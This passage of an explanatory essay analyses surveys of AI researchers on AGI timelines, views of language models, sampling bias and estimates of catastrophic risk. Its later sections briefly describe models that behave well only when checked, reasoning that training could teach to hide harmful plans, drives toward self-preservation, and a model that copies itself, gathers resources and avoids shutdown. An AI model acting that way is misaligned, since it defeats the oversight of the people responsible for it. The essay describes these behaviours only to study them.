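Nobody can yet check a forecast of HLMI in 2042, but the surveys also ask about events that come sooner. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and to fine-tune an open-source language model by itself, by 2028. These forecasts look cautious now. By September 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

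The forecasts about mathematics look much worse. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Less than three years later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. That is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, so if the solution is correct, it came 14 years before the panel's 2040 deadline.

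Respondents understandably missed this, because reasoning models didn't exist yet. They judged tasks by how hard people find them, and few people can prove a new theorem. But computers can check proofs, which turned out to matter more for AI developers than how hard proofs are for people.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for replacing truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for replacing AI researchers. They seem to have become more optimistic about automating some desk work and less optimistic about automating work that involves moving around and handling things.

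Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the 2023 survey. This is partly a result of the method, though it could also mean that researchers were too optimistic in 2016. AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, even those that a machine had arguably already done. A gamma curve starts on the day of the survey, so it can't reach 50 percent in the past. A task that the 2016 respondents put at 2021 would therefore get a later date in 2023 even if a machine had done it in 2020.

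In another 2026 post, on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But progress on benchmarks is the easiest kind to measure and probably the fastest. An expert could greatly underestimate benchmark scores in 2026 and still be right about when machines will be able to do most jobs.

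Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that specialists have often forecast badly in their own subjects. They add that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works when the errors cancel out, but if most researchers underestimate the same thing, as they did with mathematics, surveying more of them doesn't help.

### Do earlier dates show more faith in language models?

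Long before LLMs, researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reported a 2012–13 survey in which the median respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. The median in a smaller 2011 poll was 2050. The 2012–13 definition was easier to meet, since a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Still, researchers could evidently expect human-level AI in the 2040s without any particular method in mind.

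The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is better evidence of what researchers thought about LLMs. Grace and colleagues note that this period also brought public letters about the dangers of AI and the first moves by governments to regulate it, but the most obvious technical developments were ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers are unlikely to have moved their dates so far without being impressed by language models.

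Researchers can be impressed by LLMs without thinking that LLMs are enough to reach AGI. LLMs have attracted enormous amounts of money and many new researchers to AI, which could lead to an earlier breakthrough in some other method. They can also write code for researchers working on methods to replace them.

AAAI's survey and AI Impacts' fourth round ran at about the same time, and AI Impacts draws its respondents from six venues, including AAAI's conference. About three-quarters of AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI, while AI Impacts' forecast date for HLMI moved five years closer. The two groups overlapped enough to suggest that many researchers hold both views.

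The views are also numerically consistent. Suppose a researcher sees a 20 percent chance that current methods are enough for AGI, and is sure that if they are, AGI will arrive by 2042. She sees an 80 percent chance that AGI needs a breakthrough, and if it does, a 37.5 percent chance that it will arrive by 2042. Her total probability of AGI by 2042 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375, or 50 percent. She would answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question about scaling, and "2042" if asked for the year by which AGI is as likely as not.

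A year later, she hears about promising work on systems that keep learning after training. She raises her estimate from three chances in eight to five in eight, so her probability of AGI by 2042 rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 5/8, or 70 percent. Her 50 percent date is now earlier, but she still gives current methods a 20 percent chance of being enough.

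## Whose views do the surveys represent?

The surveys mainly represent researchers who publish papers, work at universities and chose to answer. Academics made up about two-thirds of respondents in AAAI's survey, 73 percent in Michael and colleagues' and 79 percent in Højer and colleagues'. Who answers matters because opinions about LLMs differ between groups of researchers, sometimes by 30 percentage points or more.

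### Career stage, field and goals

In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 77 percent of senior researchers denied that current LLM-based systems are intelligent. Students and postdocs were more evenly split, with 56 percent of students and 48 percent of postdocs calling the systems intelligent.

The gap is large, but the younger groups were probably small. Of all respondents, 29 percent called current systems intelligent. If everyone except students and postdocs said so about as rarely as the senior researchers did, students and postdocs made up about a fifth of the sample, or some 65 people. With around 30 people in each group, the margin of error is about 17 points. The p-value for an effect of career stage was 0.033, which is fairly weak evidence, and Højer and colleagues also tested several other groupings, which makes a chance finding more likely. They found no significant differences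 between demographic groups in what respondents expected of future systems.

If the gap is real, it could have two causes. Senior researchers have seen earlier methods look promising and then stall, so experience may make people sceptical. Or the generations may differ, since many students entered the field because of LLMs. A single survey can't distinguish these causes. In the first case, today's students will grow more sceptical as they get older, and in the second, the field will grow less sceptical as older researchers retire.

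Different definitions of intelligence explain little of this disagreement. Researchers at all career stages chose nearly the same criteria for intelligence, so they must have disagreed mostly about whether LLMs meet them. However, students chose interaction with an environment less often than others did, and postdocs chose embodiment less often. Chatbots do badly on both criteria, so leaving them out makes it a little easier to call a chatbot intelligent.

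Computational linguists were among the most sceptical, with 86 percent denying that current systems are intelligent, compared with 73 percent of those who gave AI as their main field and about 55 percent of cognitive scientists. This may be because computational linguists know a lot about how language works and should be good at spotting a model that is only imitating it. It may also be because they spent years on methods that LLMs have largely replaced, which gives them a reason to find LLMs unimpressive.

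Only 16 percent of respondents (48 people) said they wanted to create technology they would call intelligent. This group was more likely than others to consider current and future LLM-based systems intelligent. Respondents who study how technology and society affect each other were more likely to disagree strongly that such systems are intelligent. Both associations were modest, at roughly 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

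It's unclear whether the goal or the belief comes first. Researchers may try to build intelligent systems because they think LLMs are nearly intelligent, or they may think so because they have spent years trying to build them. Højer and colleagues suspect that even 16 percent overstates how many researchers have this goal, because a survey about intelligence attracts people who are interested in it. If so, the 29 percent who called current systems intelligent may be slightly too high as well.

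### Gender and region

Respondents to the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues were evenly split overall on whether a text-only model could understand language, but answers differed widely between groups.

| Group | Agreed that a text-only model could understand language (%) |
|---|---|
| Men | 58 |
| Women | 37 |
| Researchers in the United States | 61 |
| Researchers in Europe | 31 |

Women were also more likely than men to think that some important language problems would require explicit linguistic structure (65 percent versus 42 percent). Michael and colleagues don't explain these differences. Men and women may tend to work in different subfields, and Americans may be closer to the companies that build the largest models.

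The regional difference affects the overall result because the sample overrepresented Americans. They made up 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Researchers in Asia and the Pacific made up 8 percent of respondents but 26 percent of members.

A rough correction is possible. If 58 percent of the sample agreed at a rate of 61 percent and the whole sample agreed at 51 percent, then respondents outside the United States agreed at about 37 percent. Giving Americans their share of the ACL's membership changes the total to

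0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37 ≈ 45 percent

After the correction, the even split becomes a modest majority against. The correction assumes researchers who answered in each region think like those who didn't, and it can't make up for how few Asian researchers took part. Support for the step claim would probably change by less than six points, because none of the ten strongest correlations between a demographic group and an opinion involved that claim.

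The strongest of those correlations was 0.25, weaker than many of the correlations between opinions. A researcher's view of language models is therefore easier to predict from whether she thinks the field focuses too much on scale than from the fact that she works in Europe.

Asian researchers may be the most important group underrepresented in the surveys of language researchers. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America. Only 3 percent of respondents to the 2022 language survey were in China, compared with 9 percent of ACL members. Højer and colleagues drew most of their respondents from north-western Europe and North America, so neither survey is good evidence of what Chinese researchers think about LLMs.

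### What a margin of error leaves out

For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is largest when opinion is evenly split (p = 0.5). It is then 9.7 percentage points for the 103 people in the Cybernews poll and 4.5 points for a sample of 475, the total number of participants in AAAI's survey. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

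The margin of error formula only accounts for chance variation in a random sample. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its presidential election poll, which would have given it a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. It still predicted the wrong winner because the people who replied differed from other voters, and more replies of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

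Surveys of AI researchers can also suffer from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't. Michael and colleagues heard from 327 of the 6,323 people in their target group, or about 5 percent. If all 327 took a side on the step claim, the 57 percent who accepted it were 186 people. The views of the other 5,996 are unknown.

- If none of them accepted the claim, the true figure for the whole group was 186 ÷ 6,323, or about 3 percent.
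- If all of them accepted it, the true figure was (186 + 5,996) ÷ 6,323, or about 98 percent.

The survey by itself therefore rules out almost nothing. This range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't answer, so it narrows by only one point for each point added to the response rate. In 2023 AI Impacts got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15 percent, which leaves a range 85 points wide. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent. Even that rate would leave a range of 74 points, so almost no survey of experts would be informative by this standard.

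It's more informative to calculate how different the people who didn't answer would have to be to reverse a result.

| Statement in the 2022 survey | Respondents who agreed | Agreement among non-respondents that would make the whole group evenly split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Scaling will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 52% | 35 points |

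The narrow majority for the step claim would disappear if nonrespondents were seven points less favourable than respondents. This is easily possible, since men and women differed by 21 points on a related question. The majority against the scaling claim is much safer. It would disappear only if nonrespondents were three times as likely as respondents to accept the claim, a larger gap than that between Americans and Europeans on language understanding.

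### Who answers, and why

People who care a lot about AGI have the strongest reason to answer a survey about it, so AI Impacts described its survey only vaguely in the invitations. In 2023 it also tested payment by offering $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another group of about the same size. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50. Payment should make a sample more representative, because it gives people with no strong views a reason to take part.

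Grace and colleagues then looked for signs that the respondents were unusual, and found no bias that would have changed the results much. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, and only 10.3 percent about its social effects, so enthusiasts and campaigners can't have dominated the sample. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, and over 90 percent of those who saw any given question answered it.

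These checks have limits. Even if women and men respond at the same rate, the women who answered could differ from the women who didn't. About 15 percent of the people who opened the survey, 492 in all, left without answering anything, and some may have left because of the subject. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on the dangers of AI, funded the study, and a critic might suspect that this influenced the choice of questions. But the team registered its analysis in advance and published the questions and the anonymised answers, so critics can check for themselves.

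The checks make extreme errors very unlikely. The true figure on the step claim could be 3 percent only if almost everyone who agreed with it took part in the survey, and AI Impacts found nothing like that among a similar group of researchers. An error of five or ten points is much more plausible.

The 2022 language survey had less protection against non-response bias than the AI Impacts surveys. Michael and colleagues openly advertised the survey and its purpose on Twitter, by email, and with flyers and stickers at a conference. About 37 percent of respondents heard of it through Twitter, and 76 percent used Twitter for work, if only to read. People who follow arguments about AGI online were therefore probably more likely to take part. But AGI was a small part of a long questionnaire that also covered peer review, ethics and carbon emissions, so the survey had no special appeal for people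 with strong views about AGI.

Højer and colleagues have no response rate to report, because nobody knows how many people saw their open invitations.

### Company staff and academics

Company leaders speak much more optimistically about AGI than most of the academics in these surveys. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, contrasted the scepticism of AAAI's respondents with statements by Sam Altman, who said that systems pointing toward AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, who said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the heads of two companies against hundreds of ordinary academics, and the head of an AI company may be far more optimistic than its employees.

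Company staff do have one clear advantage in that they see systems before anyone else. For example, OpenAI's staff had the unreleased model behind the proposed Navier–Stokes solution while outside academics were still judging LLMs' mathematical ability from weaker models. But outsiders can usually use a new model within months, so early access can explain disagreements about next year much better than disagreements about whether AGI is five or 25 years away.

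Company staff also have money and careers at stake. Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments "and they have to pay off". He thinks even their warnings serve this purpose, since a company that calls its technology too dangerous for others to run is also asking everyone to depend on that company. His argument is stronger for executives, who have to raise money, than for researchers filling in an anonymous survey, whose answers won't attract investment. Still, years of working toward a goal could affect what those researchers sincerely believe.

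Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, gave Barfield a simpler explanation, that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to take jobs at the companies developing them. The two groups could then disagree even if nobody had inside information and nobody's salary had affected their judgement. Universities would also become more sceptical without anyone changing their mind if the most enthusiastic students left for companies each year and the others stayed to become professors.

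Academics depend less on the companies' profits, but they have their own interests because they compete with companies for students, attention and influence. In the 2022 language survey, 82 percent of academics said that private firms have too much influence over the field. Company researchers evidently don't just repeat what suits their employers, since 58 percent of them said the same.

Respondents who thought firms had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale. The correlation was 0.43, the strongest Michael and colleagues found between statements in different parts of the survey. Some academics may judge large models harshly because they resent the companies that can afford them. Others may have first doubted scale on technical grounds, then come to resent the companies for pushing it. Academics can also defend their own methods, which may be why AAAI's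 respondents favoured symbolic techniques.

An academic may also be judging LLMs by an old model. Someone who tried a free chatbot once in 2023 and found that it invented references could still have called LLMs unreliable in a survey two years later. Surveys could check for this by asking respondents which models they use and how often.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If early access is the main cause, academics should move toward the companies' view once they can use the same models. If money is the main cause, staff should become more sceptical after they leave and sell their shares. If optimists choose to work at companies, new employees should already be more optimistic than their former classmates when they start work. Testing these predictions would require following the same people for several years.

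The surveys allow some direct comparisons between academics and company researchers, but they don't settle how far apart the two groups are on AGI. In the 2022 survey, the groups differed by 24 points on the influence of private firms, which corresponded to the strongest correlation between an answer and any demographic group. They were therefore probably less divided over whether large language models are a step toward AGI. Højer and colleagues found that the two groups chose similar criteria for intelligence. But they had only 59 respondents from industry, so they could easily have missed a difference of less than about 14 points in what the groups expected of future systems.

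Surveys also reach only some company researchers. AI Impacts and Michael et al. both defined their target groups by published papers, and 62 percent of the company researchers in the 2022 survey described their jobs as publication-oriented. Someone who trains a company's most advanced model and isn't allowed to publish the details would probably never get an invitation. So the people with the best access to unreleased systems, who often have the most money at stake, are the least likely to appear in the results.

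Including more company researchers would probably lower the share of sceptics in the surveys, but not necessarily by much. About 19 percent of the AAAI survey's respondents worked in corporate research. If only half of them doubted that scaling current approaches would lead to AGI, 82 percent of the other respondents must have doubted it to produce the overall figure of 76 percent. With the same rates of doubt in each group, even if company researchers had made up half the sample, the overall figure would still have been 66 percent, the average of 50 and 82.

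## Does expecting AGI raise researchers' estimates of risk?

Researchers who take AGI seriously seem to worry more about catastrophe, but the link is weak. In one study, two groups of forecasters agreed almost exactly on the chance of powerful AI this century, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

People in the field call the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate it. Each estimate combines a person's views on when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. "Doom" usually includes human extinction, and often also a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation.

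### Splitting the estimate into parts

A person's estimate for a given period, such as this century, should equal

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe without AGI)

The last part isn't zero, because weaker AI could also do enormous harm, for example by helping a small group engineer a virus. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 AI Impacts survey, 73 percent of those who answered a question about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

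Here are three hypothetical researchers.

| | Chance of AGI | Catastrophe given AGI | Catastrophe without AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 80% | 10% | 1% | 8.2% |
| David | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Elena | 80% | 1% | 1% | 1.0% |

Clara and David disagree only about whether AGI is coming, and her total risk estimate is about three times his. Elena is as sure as Clara that AGI is coming, but her total is the lowest of all.

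How much a higher chance of AGI raises a person's estimate of risk depends on how much more dangerous they think the world would be with AGI than without it. For Clara the difference is nine percentage points, so every ten points she adds to her chance of AGI adds 0.9 points to her total risk estimate. For Elena the difference is zero, so no amount of progress in language models would make her more worried. Someone who thinks AGI would protect people, for instance by stopping engineered viruses, should become less worried as AGI looks more likely.

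The same reasoning applies to famous researchers' estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both long warned about AI). LeCun thinks LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, but that alone can't explain his estimate, because he runs a company that is trying to build human-level AI another way. He must also think that such AI would be safe, or at least controllable.

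### Would AGI built from language models be more dangerous?

A researcher's view of LLMs can also affect how risky she thinks AGI itself would be, since AGI built by scaling up today's models would differ from AGI built by a method not yet invented.

If current methods are enough to reach AGI, there might be less time to prepare, because a company could get there by building a bigger data centre, without waiting for a discovery. Its rivals would know nearly the same method, so it might lose its lead if it stopped to study its system. But a breakthrough could also be abrupt. If someone discovered a much better method in 2035, the data centres built for LLMs would already be there to run it, and the jump in ability could be larger than any that scaling produced.

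Training is also opaque. Developers adjust billions of an LLM's parameters until its outputs score well, rather than programming its goals directly. A model that does what people intend could score the same as one that does so only when someone is checking. Few researchers expected this opacity to lessen quickly. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked whether users of a typical leading system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices. About 61 percent of respondents gave this less than a 40 percent chance, and about 20 percent thought it likely.

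LLMs learn human concepts from human text. An old worry about advanced AI, which Grace and colleagues put to respondents in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a machine told to get rid of the mess in a kitchen might throw out the furniture. An LLM has been trained on so much text about kitchens that it would almost certainly interpret the request correctly. An agent that learned mainly from reward, as Richard Sutton recommends, might lack this background. However, a system can represent what people want very accurately and still not act on it. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field.

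Reasoning models also write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, so a person or another program can check them for signs of a harmful plan. A system that reasoned only in numbers would offer much less to check. This advantage is limited, because the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, and training that punishes suspicious-looking steps could teach a model to leave them out.

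So a researcher who expects LLMs to lead to AGI can reasonably see either more or less danger in AGI than a colleague who expects it to come from another method. No survey appears to have asked researchers to compare the risks of AGI built from LLMs with those of AGI built another way.

### What language researchers said in 2022

Michael and colleagues asked the same people about the step claim and about large risks. Of those who took a side, 58 percent agreed that understanding the possible development of AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Of this group, 74 percent accepted the step claim, compared with 37 percent of the others.

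It's easy to work out the figures in the other direction. Out of 100 people:

| | Accept the step claim | Reject it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a priority | 43 | 15 | 58 |
| AGI should not be a priority | 16 | 26 | 42 |

Of the 59 who accept the step claim, 43 (73 percent) make AGI a priority. Of the 41 who reject it, only 15 do, a little over a third. (The survey's own figure for the step claim is 57 percent. The small difference comes from rounding and probably from people who took a side on only one of the statements.)

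The association is clear, but researchers can make AGI a priority without fearing it. The statement also mentioned benefits, so an enthusiast could agree with it. Some association was almost inevitable, since someone who thinks that nothing today leads toward AGI has little reason to tell colleagues to study it.

The survey's statement about catastrophe comes closer to measuring fear. Thirty-six percent agreed that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues report that all the statements in this part of the survey, including the step claim, were positively correlated, so people who saw recent models as steps toward AGI were at least somewhat more likely to find such a catastrophe plausible.

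But in the analysis of which answers vary together, the belief in catastrophe wasn't among the five leading items of the group labelled "Concern about Fast Progress". That group was led by the beliefs that large language models are a step toward AGI and that AGI should be a priority. The belief in catastrophe appeared instead in "Deep Learning Pessimism", with the views that research on explaining and interpreting models is on the wrong track, that most NLP research is of dubious value, and that the field's future effect on the world won't be good.

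Researchers may worry about AI for two different reasons. Some fear that it will become extremely capable. Others think it performs poorly and always will, and fear that somebody will put it in charge of something important, such as a missile-warning system that mistakes a flock of geese for an attack. A researcher in the second group could give AGI a 5 percent chance this century and still find a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. In the formula, almost all of that researcher's estimated risk would come from the part without AGI.

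The grouping is too weak to prove this. Each of the two groups explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Catastrophe had a weight of 0.25 in the pessimistic group, and the fifth item in the other group had a weight of 0.24, so catastrophe could have had almost as much weight in that group without making its list.

Trust in institutions may also matter. Women (46 percent) and members of underrepresented minorities (53 percent) were more likely than others to find catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is because technology already harms these groups disproportionately. A person can be pessimistic about how society handles powerful technology without having any particular view of language models.

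The 36 percent figure is hard to interpret. Some respondents thought nuclear war was far too high a threshold and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people are behind all of them. "Plausible" also has no fixed meaning, so a respondent who put the chance at 2 percent might have agreed while one who put it at 5 percent disagreed.

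Researchers can find a catastrophe plausible without expecting one. Most respondents (87 percent) thought NLP research would be good for the world on the whole, but about a third of them still found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. Among those who disagreed that the field's effect would be good, 60 percent found one plausible.

### Estimates of extinction

The AI Impacts surveys asked for probabilities, which avoids the problem with "plausible". In 2023, nearly all respondents judged how HLMI would turn out, and most also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues varied the wording to see how much it affected the answers.

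| What respondents judged in 2023 | Part of the formula | Answers | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming HLMI will exist | Catastrophe given AGI | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | Total | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | One portion of the total | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | Total for a limited period | 655 | 41% |

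The median answer was 5 percent for the question about the outcome of HLMI and either 5 or 10 percent for the other questions. The typical AI researcher in 2023 therefore didn't expect extinction but saw a serious chance of it.

The answers are somewhat inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the share of people who put the chance at 10 percent or more was four points higher for loss of control. Different people answered each question, so the gap could be due to chance.

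The gap between 38 and 47 percent is harder to explain that way. If AGI makes catastrophe more likely, the total must be lower than the figure that assumes AGI, because the total also includes futures without it. The answers went in the opposite direction, probably because of the question format. For the outcome of HLMI, respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, so they had to consider how much probability to assign to the good ones, which a question that mentions only extinction doesn't require.

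The wording of a question can change risk estimates by far more than a few percentage points. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so wording may affect them less, but a difference of a few points between two surveys is still weak evidence that one group is more afraid than the other.

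### Earlier dates and extreme outcomes

Researchers' estimates of risk did not rise between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. The mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median stayed at 5 percent.

These answers assume that HLMI will exist, so they leave out the most direct way expecting AGI could raise the total risk, which is by making HLMI seem more likely. Suppose the average respondent's estimate of the probability of HLMI this century rose from 70 to 80 percent. Ignoring the risk without HLMI, the total would still have fallen from 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 percent to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 percent, because the drop in the perceived danger of HLMI would have outweighed the rise in its probability.

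Part of the fall may come from a change in who answered. In 2022 about a quarter of respondents stopped before giving a usable answer to this question, while in 2023 nearly everyone gave one. Those who persisted with the long survey in 2022 may have been the people who cared most about the subject. The average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents may have become less inclined to expect either extreme.

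Differences between regions fit the formula better. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those educated in North America or Europe. But when told to assume HLMI, they gave an extremely bad outcome the same 5 percent as everyone else, and were somewhat more hopeful about an extremely good one. We would expect this pattern if people in different regions agree on how dangerous AGI would be but disagree on how soon it will come.

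The result is suggestive but not strong. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. Regional averages also don't show that the individuals who expected HLMI early were the ones who feared it. Half of the Asian respondents could have given the early dates and the other half the high estimates of extinction risk.

People who had thought more about the subject were also more worried. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. Another table in the paper appears to overstate the gap. In it, 71 percent of the first group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of the others. That is impossible if the group's median for that outcome was 5 percent,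 as the paper also reports. Two entries were probably swapped, in which case the correct figure would be 41 percent, which also fits the overall result of 38 percent.

Grace and colleagues warn that this association may exist because thinking about AI makes people worried, or because worried people spend more time thinking about it.

### Field's survey of beliefs about risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined which beliefs go with concern about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of the statements was very close to the sufficiency claim.

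| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Only 27 percent of all respondents agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI. Safety researchers were the most likely to agree and by far the most worried, which looks like good evidence that this belief is associated with worry about AGI.

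The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh (3.57 is 25 ÷ 7), so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the survey's safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme in Cambridge, where they would have read and discussed much the same material. Academics and industry staff, who made up most of the sample, hardly differed on whether existing paradigms are enough for AGI.

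Field also drew a network of the most strongly correlated beliefs, which form two clusters. People with what he calls the "AI as controllable tool" view think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can just turn them off, and that others overstate the risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view think that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should be concerned. The statement about existing paradigms isn't in the network, so concern seems to depend more on what people think advanced AI will be like than on whether they think today's methods will produce it.

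The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, which 42 percent accepted, was highly correlated with other beliefs. This does not show that when researchers expect AGI affects how much they worry, because the statement combines a date with a lack of worry. It would correlate with other signs of being unworried even if dates made no difference.

One of the open questions asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and the answers show how beliefs about AGI get mixed up with beliefs about risk. One respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another complained of people who assume that anyone warning of catastrophe is talking only about LLMs. A third thought the real danger was slow damage to society, for example from fake news and rising inequality, which does not require AGI.

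Field suggests that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. For instance, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that a system with almost any goal would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation.

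Unfamiliarity could also result from scepticism, since people who find the subject silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each side can accuse the other of ignorance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

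Researchers can also think that catastrophic risks warrant concern and that people overstate them. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

### Forecasters who agreed about powerful AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the separate parts of the formula. For this study, conducted in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Nine of the 11 sceptics were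 superforecasters.

The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31. The catastrophe in question was either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion.

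| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups assigned practically the same probability to "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. Such AI would meet many definitions of AGI.

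If nearly all the risk comes from powerful AI, the worried group's median estimates imply a probability of about 23 percent (20 ÷ 88) that such AI would lead to catastrophe. The sceptics' medians imply about 0.13 percent (0.12 ÷ 90). These figures are approximate because the two medians in each division may come from different people. Even if the sceptics had been certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of the risk would have risen only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent, so the probability of AGI, in this sense, explained essentially none of the disagreement.

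However, the groups were 405 years apart on when AI would have as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. Some sceptics argued that a system good at thinking would still need strong physical abilities to do so much damage, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people. If AGI meant AI far better than people at everything, the groups would have disagreed about when it would arrive. Part of their disagreement would then have been about how likely AGI is this century, rather than how dangerous it is. So whether people who expect AGI also tend to fear it depends on how capable they think AI must be to count as AGI.

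Rosenberg and colleagues list other causes of the disagreement, such as different views on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These views rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived.

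Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy were poor cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that was expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 1.2 points. A researcher could therefore learn that she had misjudged how capable LLMs would become and hardly change her estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

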